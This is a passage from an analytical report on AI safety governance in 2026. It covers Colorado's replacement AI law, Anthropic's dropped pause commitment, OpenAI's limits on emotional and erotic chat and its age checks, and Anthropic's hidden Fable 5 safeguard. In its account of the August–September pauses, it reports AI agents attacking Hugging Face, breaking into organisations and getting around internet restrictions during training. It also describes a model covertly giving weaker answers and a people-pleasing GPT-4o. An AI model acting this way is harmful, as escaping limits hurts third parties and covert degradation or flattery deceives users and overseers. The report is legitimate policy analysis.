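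The original lead time of twenty months probably mattered more than the five-month extension. It gave opponents time to press for changes, and the officials' promise gave them reason to expect they would succeed. But without the lead time, Polis might have vetoed the bill, as the governors of California and Virginia did with similar bills.

Defenders of the replacement say the act was unworkable and negotiation preserved its important parts. Some complaints were about real design faults. The head of the state's bankers' association told the 2025 committee that, under Rodriguez's revision, banks would have to notify customers every time they declined a card payment for suspected fraud. The 2026 law fixes that problem in a few lines by excluding fraud prevention. The complaint about impact assessments was that they would cost too much, and the June 2024 letter warned of "prohibitively high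 costs" without giving a figure. The act never took effect, so nobody found out what compliance would cost.

In 2024 the three officials wanted to end advance disclosure and replace the right of appeal with a right to complain to the attorney general. Negotiation kept both advance notices and human review in the 2026 law, which won support from both parties and should therefore be harder to repeal. But the 2024 act was meant to make companies look for discrimination before it hurt anyone. The new law drops that requirement, which makes it a replacement even though it keeps several of the old duties.

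Colorado's officials used the extra months mainly to rewrite the law. Like an ordinary deferral, the August postponement left the duties unchanged and had a fixed end date. But it happened because legislators wanted a different law, and more time to prepare would not have changed that. The EU at least tied its delay to missing standards, which can be completed.

The postponement also delayed duties that almost everyone eventually accepted. Job applicants would have started receiving notices and explanations in February 2026, but will now wait until January 2027. Rodriguez's 2025 revision would have delayed mainly the expensive parts. If legislators had taken that approach in August, the notices could have started on time while they argued about the assessments.

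### The start on January 1, 2027

The new law is due to apply to decisions made from January 1, 2027. By the same day, the attorney general must take public comment, hold at least one hearing, and adopt rules on what companies have to tell rejected applicants and how human review should work. If he uses all the time the law allows, companies will get the final rules on the day they have to follow them. Legislators gave his department an extra $46,190 for the budget year that includes this work, based on an estimate that the department would need two-fifths of a full-time employee.

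xAI's lawsuit could still delay the start, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) warned in May. The company has less to object to now. The new law has no diversity exemption, and it leaves out a general chatbot if its maker does not market it for important decisions and its usage policy forbids them. Replacing the act did not end the federal campaign against it, however. In July a Trump administration proposal aimed at state AI laws still named the repealed Colorado act, as reported by Sequeira (2026), in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*.

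Starting in January 2028, the attorney general must report to legislators each year how many cases the office has brought and how many companies it has given time to fix a violation. That duty expires at the start of 2030, so legislators can expect only two reports.

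## Anthropic's pause commitment and competition between developers

Colorado's legislators could impose their AI law on every company doing business in the state, but a developer that adopts a safety requirement binds only itself. In 2023 Anthropic promised to stop training or releasing models that it could not make safe enough. It never paused under this promise, and it withdrew the promise in February 2026 because it feared that a pause would let less careful rivals overtake it.

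### Thresholds and safeguards in the old policy

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) was the last edition in which the company promised "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risk to an acceptable level. That edition listed four dangerous abilities and what each would require.

| If a model could | Anthropic would need |
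|---|---|
| Significantly help people with a basic science education make and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon | Protection against misuse, and against theft of the model by criminals and other non-state attackers |
| Substantially help a moderately funded state weapons programme | A stricter level of both protections, which Anthropic had not yet defined |
| Do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic | The same protection against theft as in the first row, plus a written case that it had reduced the risk from models with harmful goals of their own |
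| Dramatically speed up AI development | At least enough security to stop theft by states, and probably a written case |

If Anthropic's tests could not show that a model was safely below a threshold, it had to treat the model as having crossed it. If the safeguards for the first row weren't ready, it could use quicker measures that gave the same assurance, such as blocking answers on a topic. Failing that, it would withdraw the model, or delete it if it could not be protected from theft. It would also pause the training of any equally capable model until its security was good enough. Anthropic expected that it would rarely need these harsher steps.

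The thresholds changed what Anthropic did at least once. In May 2025 it could no longer show that the weapons risk in the first row was low, so it switched on the matching safeguards, including classifiers that block dangerous requests and answers. The security standard also first applied that month, but Anthropic narrowed it so that it no longer had to stop theft by employees with access to the systems that handle its models. Anthropic argued that the weapons risk came mainly from large numbers of users getting past the safeguards. That may be right, but the change still softened the standard slightly.

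In the policy, Anthropic said it would look for ways to "improve and strengthen" its approach. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI, points out that Anthropic had also left itself a way to weaken it. In 2023 Anthropic said it might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer coming close to causing a global catastrophe. The second version of this exception, from October 2024, was much broader. It allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was "on track to imminently pass", a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then have to press the US government to regulate.

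### What Anthropic removed, kept and added

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on February 24, separates what the company will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It recommends that any developer of a sufficiently dangerous model make a strong argument that it has contained the risk. For the most dangerous models, this would probably require security that can resist well-resourced attackers, including states. Anthropic had previously required these or similar measures of itself, but it now says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

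Anthropic also removed the threshold for automating an entry-level researcher, which its models were approaching. Two weeks earlier, in its log of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) had concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the threshold, but that ruling this out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult". The timing looks convenient, but the removal saved Anthropic little work, because crossing the threshold would mainly have required a written case about the risk of sabotage by the model, and Anthropic had just published a report on that subject.

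Anthropic kept the safeguards it already had in place, and it still promises to maintain or improve its protections against people using its models to make chemical or biological weapons, whatever its rivals do.

It also added two kinds of public document. One, a Frontier Safety Roadmap, lists nonbinding goals that Anthropic will grade itself on, such as keeping central records of its AI development and having AI search them for signs of misconduct. By April, Anthropic had met two of its goals. One of these was only to launch some experimental security projects, and Anthropic replaced it with more detailed goals.

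Risk Reports, due every three to six months, are the more important addition. Anthropic must use them to estimate the overall danger from its models, including some it uses only internally, and to explain why it is going ahead. If it relies partly on the argument that rivals pose similar dangers, it must also compare its safeguards with theirs and describe what it did to encourage regulation. When that argument is a major part of its justification, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report.

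These reports could reveal a danger that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason to play down. But Anthropic writes them itself, and an outside review is required only if a report covers an extremely capable model and omits information that a safety researcher would need. Since April, the trust has also been able to request a review.

### When Anthropic would still delay

Anthropic has retained two promises to delay, both limited to models it calls "highly capable." Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective July 8, defines such a model as one that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times their cost, or one that helps double the overall pace of AI progress.

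| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will very soon have a highly capable model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor is close to one | To delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with a highly capable model, or close to one, can make such an argument | To delay until its own protection is at least as good as theirs |
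| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
| Anthropic has no clear lead, and at least one highly capable competitor has weak safeguards or reveals too little to judge | Nothing definite, though it would "strongly consider pausing" |

A single careless or secretive competitor puts Anthropic in the last row. Secrecy is enough because Anthropic must wait for its own safeguards to match its competitors' only if it has strong evidence about those competitors. Under the old policy, uncertainty about a model was a reason for caution, but Anthropic is now free to continue when it is uncertain about its competitors.

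The pause commitment's restriction to highly capable models also matters. Suppose a new model can stand in for one of the few hundred experts able to design a novel biological weapon, but cannot automate AI research. The old policy would probably have required the stricter, still undefined safeguards before Anthropic could release it. Under the new policy, Anthropic promises to extend its current protections to more uses and to share its findings with policymakers, but it does not promise to delay release until better protections exist.

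### Would one developer's pause help?

Anthropic's main defence for giving up its pause commitment is that catastrophic risk depends on what every leading developer does. If it stopped to build safeguards while others carried on without them, the least careful companies would set the pace. Anthropic concedes that this has not happened yet, so it gave up the requirement because of a forecast, as William Coleman did with air bags.

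The argument is most convincing when a competitor already offers an equally dangerous model, because criminals refused by one company can go to the other. It is weaker for the first company to offer such a model. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), objects that Anthropic is now willing to cross a dangerous threshold before anyone else, even if that adds a lot of risk. Anthropic's promise to delay when it has a clear lead partly answers this objection, but it doesn't help if Anthropic is only two months ahead and a rival will soon catch up.

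Williams and Freund think a pause would also have been a credible sign to people outside Anthropic that the company took the danger seriously, and might have moved governments to act. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite and explained it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), argues instead that in the current political climate a pause would make Anthropic look alarmist and help its competitors raise money and hire. He also thinks a proposal to slow down is more persuasive from a company that is winning. Karnofsky is probably right about a pause based on ambiguous laboratory tests, but a pause after a visible accident might be received very differently.

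### Would a slower Anthropic lose influence?

Anthropic also argues that falling behind would leave it unable to do useful safety research. This is plausible, since researchers need access to the most advanced models to study their dangers, and a struggling company has less money to spend on such research.

But the argument has no criterion for when a company should stop. Mowshowitz quotes the journalist Garrison Lovely, who says that a company convinced its participation improves the race will never find a reason to drop out. A company could justify each new model this way, however dangerous, because stopping would always reduce its influence over the next one.

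Williams and Freund accept that competition is a real problem, but say that by its own logic, Anthropic should have been pushing harder for regulation that binds all developers. They also worry that other developers will copy Anthropic's retreat but not its new reports. Eleven companies adopted safety frameworks after Anthropic did, many of them modelled on its policy, and legislators in California, New York and the EU drew on those frameworks. Karnofsky himself observes that legislators find it easier to require what companies already do. Mowshowitz replies that this is a reason to keep making commitments, because without them legislators have less to build on.

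The loss of pressure on rivals may be smaller than this suggests. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee quoted by Mowshowitz, says few other companies had adopted the substance of Anthropic's old approach. Its example persuaded them to publish frameworks, but there is little evidence that it persuaded them to accept a costly pause.

### Do costly thresholds discourage honesty?

Karnofsky's best argument is that if crossing a threshold could halt development for years, everyone involved in deciding whether a model has crossed it has a reason to find that it hasn't. He thinks that stopping theft by states would have required such a halt, or restrictions with a similar effect. When Anthropic (2026) announced the new policy, it cited the research institute RAND, which calls security against the most capable state attackers "currently not possible".

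The tests are inconclusive enough to allow wishful thinking. Anthropic's models now pass most of the quick biology tests, so the company can't argue that the risk is low. But passing them does not prove that someone could build a weapon with the models' help. Anthropic supported a laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous. Such trials also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

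Events in May 2025 support Karnofsky's view. Anthropic adopted safeguards that were difficult but feasible, without waiting for proof that they were necessary. He concludes that a company should set itself ambitious but achievable targets.

Even so, Anthropic's incentive to misjudge whether a model had crossed a threshold was not a sufficient reason to drop the pause. Anthropic could have kept the pause and let outsiders make that judgment. The new policy also leaves the incentive in place, because the remaining promises to delay apply only if Anthropic finds that a model is highly capable. Chris Painter of METR, an organisation that tests AI models, warned that without fixed thresholds, danger could rise gradually, with no single moment that sets off an alarm.

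### The charge of a broken promise

In the first version of the policy, Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its safeguards fell behind. When a critic complained that the conditions for a pause were unclear, the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger quoted that commitment and accused the critic of not having read the policy. Oliver Habryka, another critic, says that employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company.

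Karnofsky answers that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and had said it might if other developers did not accept similar limits. But he admits that people could easily think Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. Hubinger now says he meant only that the policy stated clearly where the lines were, not that they would never move. Thomas concedes that he and other employees made the commitments sound firmer than they should have.

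The policy allowed Anthropic to revise it, but that doesn't answer the complaint, because people relied on the promise when they decided whether to work for Anthropic, support it or press for stricter laws instead. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic was right to announce that it would not keep the promise, but that it should still lose trust as a result. Williams and Freund also prefer an open change to a promise that Anthropic would not have kept in practice. They think the public lost less than it might appear, because they had never thought a pause was likely.

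### OpenAI's adjustment clause

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) addresses the same competitive problem without dropping the company's requirements in advance. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own. It must first confirm that the danger has changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that it will not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

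OpenAI's clause has a better trigger than Anthropic's old one because it requires an actual release, whereas Anthropic could have acted when a competitor was only about to cross a threshold. It is also better than Anthropic's current policy in one respect. OpenAI's requirement stays in force unless a rival's conduct gives OpenAI a reason to change it, while Anthropic's stricter requirement applies only after competitors have met it or fallen far behind.

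However, OpenAI decides for itself whether it has met the conditions, and nothing obliges it to restore its safeguards if the competitor later improves. The promise to stay ahead of the other developer requires little if that developer has no safeguards. The clause restricts OpenAI only when it lowers standards in response to a careless release, so it can still rewrite the whole framework, as Anthropic did.

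### The pauses of August and September 2026

Six months after Anthropic argued that it should not bind itself to pause alone, Anthropic and OpenAI both paused some of their work. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week halt to part of the training of its latest models after a swarm of its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. OpenAI also kept its largest planned training run of this kind on hold until August 28. Anthropic had disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it reported that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

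OpenAI went further in September, after an agent in training got around its internet restrictions. According to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), the company said it would pause all other tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models. It planned to resume training only when confident in additional safeguards.

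Neither company waited for its rivals to stop, which shows a limit of the competitor argument. When a developer's own agents are attacking other people's computers, stopping them protects the victims whatever other companies do. The argument applies much better to dangerous knowledge that users could get from another company's model. Anthropic's policy covers both kinds of danger, but Anthropic gave up its general promise to pause for both.

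The pauses are weaker evidence on whether a company would lose influence by stopping. They lasted weeks or covered only some work, and OpenAI began releasing its GPT-6 Astra model on September 3, soon after the first pause. Competitors carried on, with Anthropic launching Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22 and Google announcing Gemini 4 Argon on September 30, days after OpenAI's broader halt. A halt of several years, which Karnofsky feared, might well have left a developer unable to compete.

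The pauses also came after the harm, while Anthropic's old thresholds were meant to stop a dangerous model before it hurt anyone. Karnofsky can fairly say that Anthropic paused without a binding commitment. Mowshowitz had promised to admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at significant cost, but a few weeks without some training environments probably doesn't meet that condition.

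In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 12, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down together. He proposed putting outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed unilaterally to the evaluators. ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed and pledged to match that commitment.

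Altman's response shows that a rival may adopt an easy, visible safeguard within days. Developers agreed much less about slowing down. According to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026), Meta's Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, although his own company had delayed a model. This supports Anthropic's claim that it could not count on everyone to stop. Amodei's call partly answers the complaint that Anthropic wasn't asking loudly enough for collective limits, but it came almost seven months after the company dropped its own pause commitment.

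### Deferred, softened or abandoned?

Anthropic did more than defer its duty to pause until others joined. If every highly capable competitor adopted strong safeguards, Anthropic would have to match them or wait, which would restore much of the old protection against the most advanced models. But this condition has no deadline, and a single competitor can prevent it from being met. Even then, the promise would not cover models that are dangerous in other ways, such as one that can design a biological weapon but cannot automate AI research.

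Anthropic dropped its general commitment to pause alone and replaced part of it with public reporting. It kept a narrower commitment to pause that applies when it has a clear lead or when all its capable rivals are careful. It is still working on the safeguards it recommends to the industry, so it has not abandoned the aim behind the original commitment. The evaluators it proposed in September could make its remaining promises more useful, because if they worked inside every leading company and published their findings, Anthropic could no longer justify continuing development by saying it did not know how careful its competitors were.

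## OpenAI's limits on emotional and sexual conversations

OpenAI's limits on how ChatGPT talks about feelings and sex affected users directly, unlike Anthropic's pause commitment, which never blocked anyone's request. Some users protested the limits, while bereaved families, regulators and OpenAI's own advisers asked for stricter ones. OpenAI gave the protesters one temporary concession and one promise that it has not carried out.

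| Product or safeguard | What it is | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | An older model that some users were attached to | Gone from ChatGPT since February 13, 2026, but kept for outside developers |
| Safety routing | Switches sensitive messages to a different model | In use in October 2025, later position unclear |
| Age prediction | Estimates whether a user is under 18 | In use since January 2026 |
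| "Adult mode" | Would allow erotic text for adults | On hold since March 2026, with no date |

### GPT-4o's withdrawal and return

In August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and withdrew GPT-4o, which some users had come to see as a friend or romantic partner. It brought GPT-4o back within 24 hours after paying customers protested, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. Nolan (2025) reports in *Sam Altman wants to ‘treat adults like adults’* that one petition to keep the model gathered almost 6,000 signatures.

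OpenAI (2026) later explained that some subscribers had wanted more time to move work such as creative brainstorming to another model, and had preferred GPT-4o's style. These were complaints about the product, but the style users missed was also a hazard, so bringing GPT-4o back restored some of the risk. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) describes GPT-4o as people-pleasing. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* says that GPT-5 was better at avoiding unhealthy emotional reliance and gave over 25% fewer poor responses in mental-health emergencies.

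In September OpenAI began testing safety routing. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that when a conversation turned to sensitive or emotional topics, the system might switch to a reasoning model or to a version of GPT-5 designed for such topics (quoted in Willison, 2025). It would route each message separately, so a subscriber could keep using GPT-4o to brainstorm, while a message about despair might go to GPT-5. In effect, routing was an interim protection that made it safer to leave the old model available.

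OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT for good on February 13, 2026. It said only 0.1% of users still chose the model on a given day and its newer models had made the change practical. That percentage understates GPT-4o's popularity among users who had access, because OpenAI had restored it only for paying subscribers. Still, the six-month reprieve worked as a real deferral, because users got time to adapt and OpenAI improved the replacement before going through with the withdrawal.

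### Four complaints from one user

A novelist might be using GPT-4o to draft a scene in which a widower considers suicide when ChatGPT switches her to GPT-5 without telling her. She may find GPT-5's prose colder, which a better writing model would fix. She may object to the unannounced switch, which a notice would fix without weakening the safeguard. She may also complain that the system mistook fiction for a real crisis, which is a false positive.

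Or she may believe that an adult in real distress should be free to choose which model she confides in. Only this last complaint is an objection to the restriction itself, and OpenAI cannot resolve it without giving up some protection.

All four complaints contributed to the same protest. Members of the movement to keep GPT-4o told Nolan's magazine, Fortune, that they worried about OpenAI moving them to GPT-5 "without consent or notification." Turley had said that ChatGPT would name the active model when asked, but a user who doesn't suspect a switch has no reason to ask. OpenAI could have met this complaint easily, as Anthropic could have when users protested against its hidden safeguards in Claude Fable 5. The petition is weak evidence of opposition to routing, because it called for keeping a model rather than removing a safeguard.

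### OpenAI's figures on users in distress

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives the company's estimates of the percentage of users who show signs of serious distress or unhealthy attachment. Platformer, a technology newsletter, converted the percentages into numbers of people, based on ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users.

| Sign | Share of weekly users | Approximate number of people | Share of messages | Reduction in undesired answers, GPT-5 compared with GPT-4o |
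|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% | 39% |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05%, including implicit signs | 52% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% | 42% |

OpenAI produced the estimates by writing detailed descriptions of each kind of conversation and searching real traffic for matches. Outside clinicians reviewed the descriptions, but OpenAI did the measuring. It called the results an initial analysis and warned that they could change materially as its methods improved.

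Such rare events are hard to count. If a detector wrongly flagged one in every thousand unaffected users, it would produce about 800,000 false positives a week, more than the whole estimate for psychosis and mania. OpenAI acknowledged that it had to tolerate some false positives to catch enough real cases, but it did not publish the rate. Its detection also misses some people, so the true numbers could be higher or lower. The groups overlap, so adding them would count some people twice.

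The estimates also don't show that ChatGPT caused anyone's distress. Any service with 800 million users will have many who are ill or suicidal, and lonely people may be especially likely to talk to a chatbot. The attachment figure is more closely tied to the product because it concerns a bond with ChatGPT itself.

The last column of the table comes from psychiatrists and psychologists who compared answers from the two models. Their comparison is the best published evidence for routing people away from GPT-4o. But OpenAI recruited the experts and chose difficult conversations for them to judge, and the experts agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* says that error rates on its difficult automated tests do not represent ordinary traffic.

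Together, the flagged messages make up at most 0.09% of all messages. A safeguard that affected only those would rarely bother anyone else. Turley described a broader safeguard, covering "sensitive and emotional topics", and OpenAI did not say how many messages it redirected. If it redirected far more than 0.09%, some of the anger was about poor targeting, and OpenAI could improve the targeting without abandoning the safeguard.

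### Altman's promise to adults

On October 14, 2025, Sam Altman announced that OpenAI would relax ChatGPT's restrictions. According to Ekpotu (2026), in *OpenAI Delays ChatGPT ‘Adult Mode’ Yet Again*, Altman said OpenAI had made ChatGPT very restrictive to protect people with mental-health problems, which made it less useful and enjoyable for many people without them. He said OpenAI could now "safely relax the restrictions in most cases." It would also let verified adults have erotic conversations as it introduced fuller age checks, planned for December.

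When critics objected, Altman said OpenAI was not "the elected moral police of the world", and that it would still put safety ahead of freedom for teenagers. His position has a reasonable basis, because if about one user in 670 shows signs of unhealthy attachment, a ban on erotica restricts many adults who show none. Some OpenAI employees also worried that the ban followed the same logic as past bans on gay and transgender subjects, according to *OpenAI's Bid to Allow X-rated Talk Is Freaking Out Its Own Advisers*, a March 2026 Wall Street Journal article syndicated in Hindustan Times.

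OpenAI also faced commercial pressure. xAI had already given its chatbot Grok a sexualised character, and Meta allowed romantic role play on adult accounts. Altman had suggested that explicit content would probably bring growth and revenue. A user whom ChatGPT refuses can easily find a more permissive chatbot, even if that user is a teenager. Tests by the child-safety group Common Sense Media found that Grok and Meta AI sometimes sent sexual content to teens. OpenAI's ban therefore stopped one of the most widely used chatbots from offering such conversations, though some determined minors could still have them elsewhere.

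### Pressure for stricter limits

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself in April 2025, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicide. By March 2026 the company faced at least eight lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to users' deaths, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). OpenAI told investors that they were among the main risks to its business. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection regulator, had also opened an inquiry into how chatbots interact with minors.

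In January 2026, OpenAI told its council of outside experts on well-being that it was going ahead with erotica despite their reservations. The Journal's sources said the council unanimously opposed the plan. Members warned that erotic conversations could make adults emotionally dependent on ChatGPT and that minors would find ways to access them. OpenAI's own staff had listed similar risks, including compulsive use and the loss of offline relationships.

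Investors also opposed the plan. The Next Web, citing the Financial Times, reports that some asked why OpenAI would risk its reputation for a product with "relatively small upside." Unlike in the air-bag and EU cases, much of the market pressure here favoured keeping the restriction. OpenAI's later restraint is therefore weaker evidence that it would keep an unpopular safeguard when investors wanted it removed.

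### What a 12 percent error rate would mean

OpenAI had planned since September 2025 to estimate users' ages, and it began using its age-prediction system widely in January 2026. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), the system uses how long an account has existed, when and how its owner uses it, and the owner's stated age. If the estimate is uncertain, ChatGPT applies the restrictions for minors. Adults wrongly placed under these restrictions can have them lifted by sending a selfie to Persona, an identity-checking service.

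OpenAI published no error rate with the launch. The most widely repeated figure comes from the Journal's article, which cited unnamed people familiar with the matter as saying that the system was "at one point" classifying minors as adults about 12% of the time. OpenAI's spokeswoman told the newspaper that the system performed about as well as others in the industry and would never be completely foolproof. The Next Web gives an error rate of about 10%, but for users in general, so it can't be used to check the Journal's figure.

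If the system mistakes 12% of minors for adults, it would misclassify up to 12 million of the about 100 million under-18s who the Journal said use ChatGPT each week. The real number is probably lower, because users who give their age as under 18 get the restrictions without any prediction. OpenAI may also have improved the system since those tests.

A minor whom the system took for an adult might still be kept out of adult mode. Ekpotu writes that users would have to verify their age and then switch the feature on. If everyone had to pass a second check that caught nine in ten minors, 12,000 of the original million would get through. But IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT's 'Adult Mode' Shifts Toward Better AI Accountability* describes a feature that would rely on age prediction alone, so all 120,000 could get in.

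OpenAI can let fewer minors through by treating more doubtful accounts as under 18, but it will then misjudge more adults. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* found that some adults were already under teenage restrictions, and that some resented giving up privacy to prove their age. If the system misjudged 5% of adults, for example, 50,000 in every million would have to prove their age or accept a version meant for teenagers.

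The error rate matters even while adult mode is on hold, because a 15-year-old whom the system misclassifies as an adult loses the safeguards OpenAI already provides for teenagers.

### Age checks as a trigger

OpenAI kept its ban on erotica and postponed only loosening it. Adults who wanted more freedom had to wait, while minors stayed protected. The promise rested on a sound principle, that a replacement protection should work before the old one is removed. American regulators had no such replacement when they dropped the seat-belt interlock.

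But Altman's condition was a poor trigger because he tied the change to the introduction of age checks without defining success. In December, Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, moved the launch to the first quarter of 2026 and made it depend on the success of age prediction, not just its introduction. Neither executive said what error rate would be low enough, and OpenAI would be judging its own system.

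Age checks also do nothing for adults who become dependent on a chatbot, which was one of the council's main worries, and they do not control what the model writes. The Next Web reports that when engineers trained models on sexual material, the models also produced illegal scenarios that were hard to filter out. OpenAI had reason to expect this, because in 2021 it found that one of its models was steering players of a text game, AI Dungeon, into violent sexual scenes they had not asked for.

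In March 2026 OpenAI postponed adult mode again, this time without setting a new date. Android Authority's *OpenAI has some bad news for ChatGPT's horniest users* (2026) quotes a spokesperson saying the company wanted to focus on "work that is a higher priority for more users right now." Later that month the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had put the plan on hold indefinitely. The company now wanted long-term research on the effects of explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding. In September Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported that OpenAI had neither cancelled the plan nor set a date for it, and that the existing restrictions still applied.

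OpenAI kept the part of its promise that protected minors, since it did not allow erotica before it had reliable age checks. It did not keep its promise to adults, because it did not loosen its limits even after age prediction was in use by January, which arguably met Altman's original condition. The research condition is sensible, and OpenAI should have included it from the start. But the company has not said what result would allow a launch, so the research could finish without settling whether to launch.

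It is also unclear how much the age checks contributed to the delay. OpenAI publicly cited its priorities, the Journal's sources cited internal concerns and technical difficulties, and the Financial Times' sources pointed to investors. OpenAI might not have launched even with perfect age checks. Users had already begun posting lists of unkept promises in December, and they will have less reason to believe OpenAI the next time it asks them to wait for a safeguard.

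OpenAI might have kept more of its users' trust by splitting up its promise of an adult mode. Ekpotu writes that, besides erotica, the mode was supposed to allow franker medical and relationship advice and darker fiction, with fewer disclaimers. These changes carry less risk than erotica and could have gone ahead without it.

### Are the substitutes ready?

In August 2026 OpenAI launched a separate version of ChatGPT for users who say they are under 18 or whom the system judges to be minors. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) says this version should not use romantic language, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings. If these restrictions work and apply to the right users, OpenAI can loosen the rules for adults with less risk to minors.

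In October, the child safety group Common Sense Media tested ChatGPT for Teens with more than 4,000 prompts from accounts registered to teenagers. The chatbot reliably refused explicit sexual role play, according to Engadget's *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*. But it gave a hotline number for only 23% of the 201 prompts that child psychiatrists had identified as calling for a crisis response, compared with 33% for the version teenagers used before. In long conversations about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders, the system sent parents few alerts or none. Daily Sabah's *ChatGPT for Teens deemed ‘unacceptable risk’ to children* reports that the researchers also found shortcomings in age estimation.

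OpenAI replied that much of the testing may have happened before the parental controls were fully active. Common Sense Media said OpenAI had confirmed beforehand that the teen features were fully launched. A delay in activating the controls could explain missing alerts but wouldn't obviously explain why the chatbot gave out fewer hotline numbers. The institute that ran the tests gets some of its funding from the OpenAI Foundation, so it has no clear financial reason to be harsh. Common Sense Media does, however, campaign for stricter rules.

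California's Adam's Law, named after Adam Raine, will limit OpenAI's freedom to judge its own age checks when it takes effect in July 2027. Its requirements include age checks, crisis referrals and parental alerts. Common Sense Media sponsored the law, and OpenAI endorsed it. According to the Los Angeles Times article *ChatGPT's teen safeguards failed to alert parents during suicide conversations, report finds* (2026), an October report found that ChatGPT failed tests tied to all three requirements.

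## Anthropic's hidden safeguards in Claude Fable 5

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, the model could give deliberately weaker answers to people who asked for help building an advanced language model, and they had no way to find out. This hid more from users than ChatGPT's unannounced model switches, which some of OpenAI's users had complained about. Researchers protested, and by the end of the next day Anthropic had agreed to make the safeguard visible, but not to remove it.

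### The safeguard missing from the launch post

Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only to vetted partners, largely because of its skill at hacking. Anthropic added safeguards to Fable 5 so it could release the model to everyone. In its launch post, Anthropic described classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for distillation, which means using one model's answers to train another. When one of these classifiers flags a request, the older and weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers it, and the user sees a notice. Anthropic said more than 95% of sessions involved no such switch.

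The post did not mention a fourth safeguard, which appeared only in the system card, a 319-page document of test results and safety disclosures. It covered "frontier LLM development", or work on the most capable large language models, such as designing AI chips and building the systems that train a model across many computers. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* (2026), an essay published the day after the launch, quotes the original passage. Fable 5 would still answer these requests, but Anthropic would make it less useful by changing the prompt, adjusting the model's internal activity or lightly retraining it. Anthropic estimated this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

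A doctoral student might ask Fable 5 to speed up the code she uses to train a small model on eight chips. She isn't competing with Anthropic, but its detection system could misclassify her request as frontier work. She would then get worse code with no warning, and might spend days looking for a mistake of her own or wrongly conclude that her method doesn't work.

### Why Anthropic hid it

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) says the company imposed the restriction because it did not want to speed up other developers, who might build equally dangerous systems without equally good safeguards. Anthropic kept the restriction secret because it worried most about developers willing to break its terms of service, which already banned using Claude to build competing models.

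Anthropic gave its technical reason for hiding the safeguards only after the protest, in a statement quoted by Willison (2026) in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*. People can probe a visible safeguard because they can see from each notice whether an attempt has failed, so a visible safeguard has to be more robust, which takes time. Anthropic said it could target a hidden one more narrowly and release it quickly, with "very few false positives."

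So Anthropic was accepting secrecy in exchange for fewer false positives. The hidden safeguard would affect fewer harmless requests like the student's than a visible one, but users would get a worse answer without being told, as they would be with a visible safeguard.

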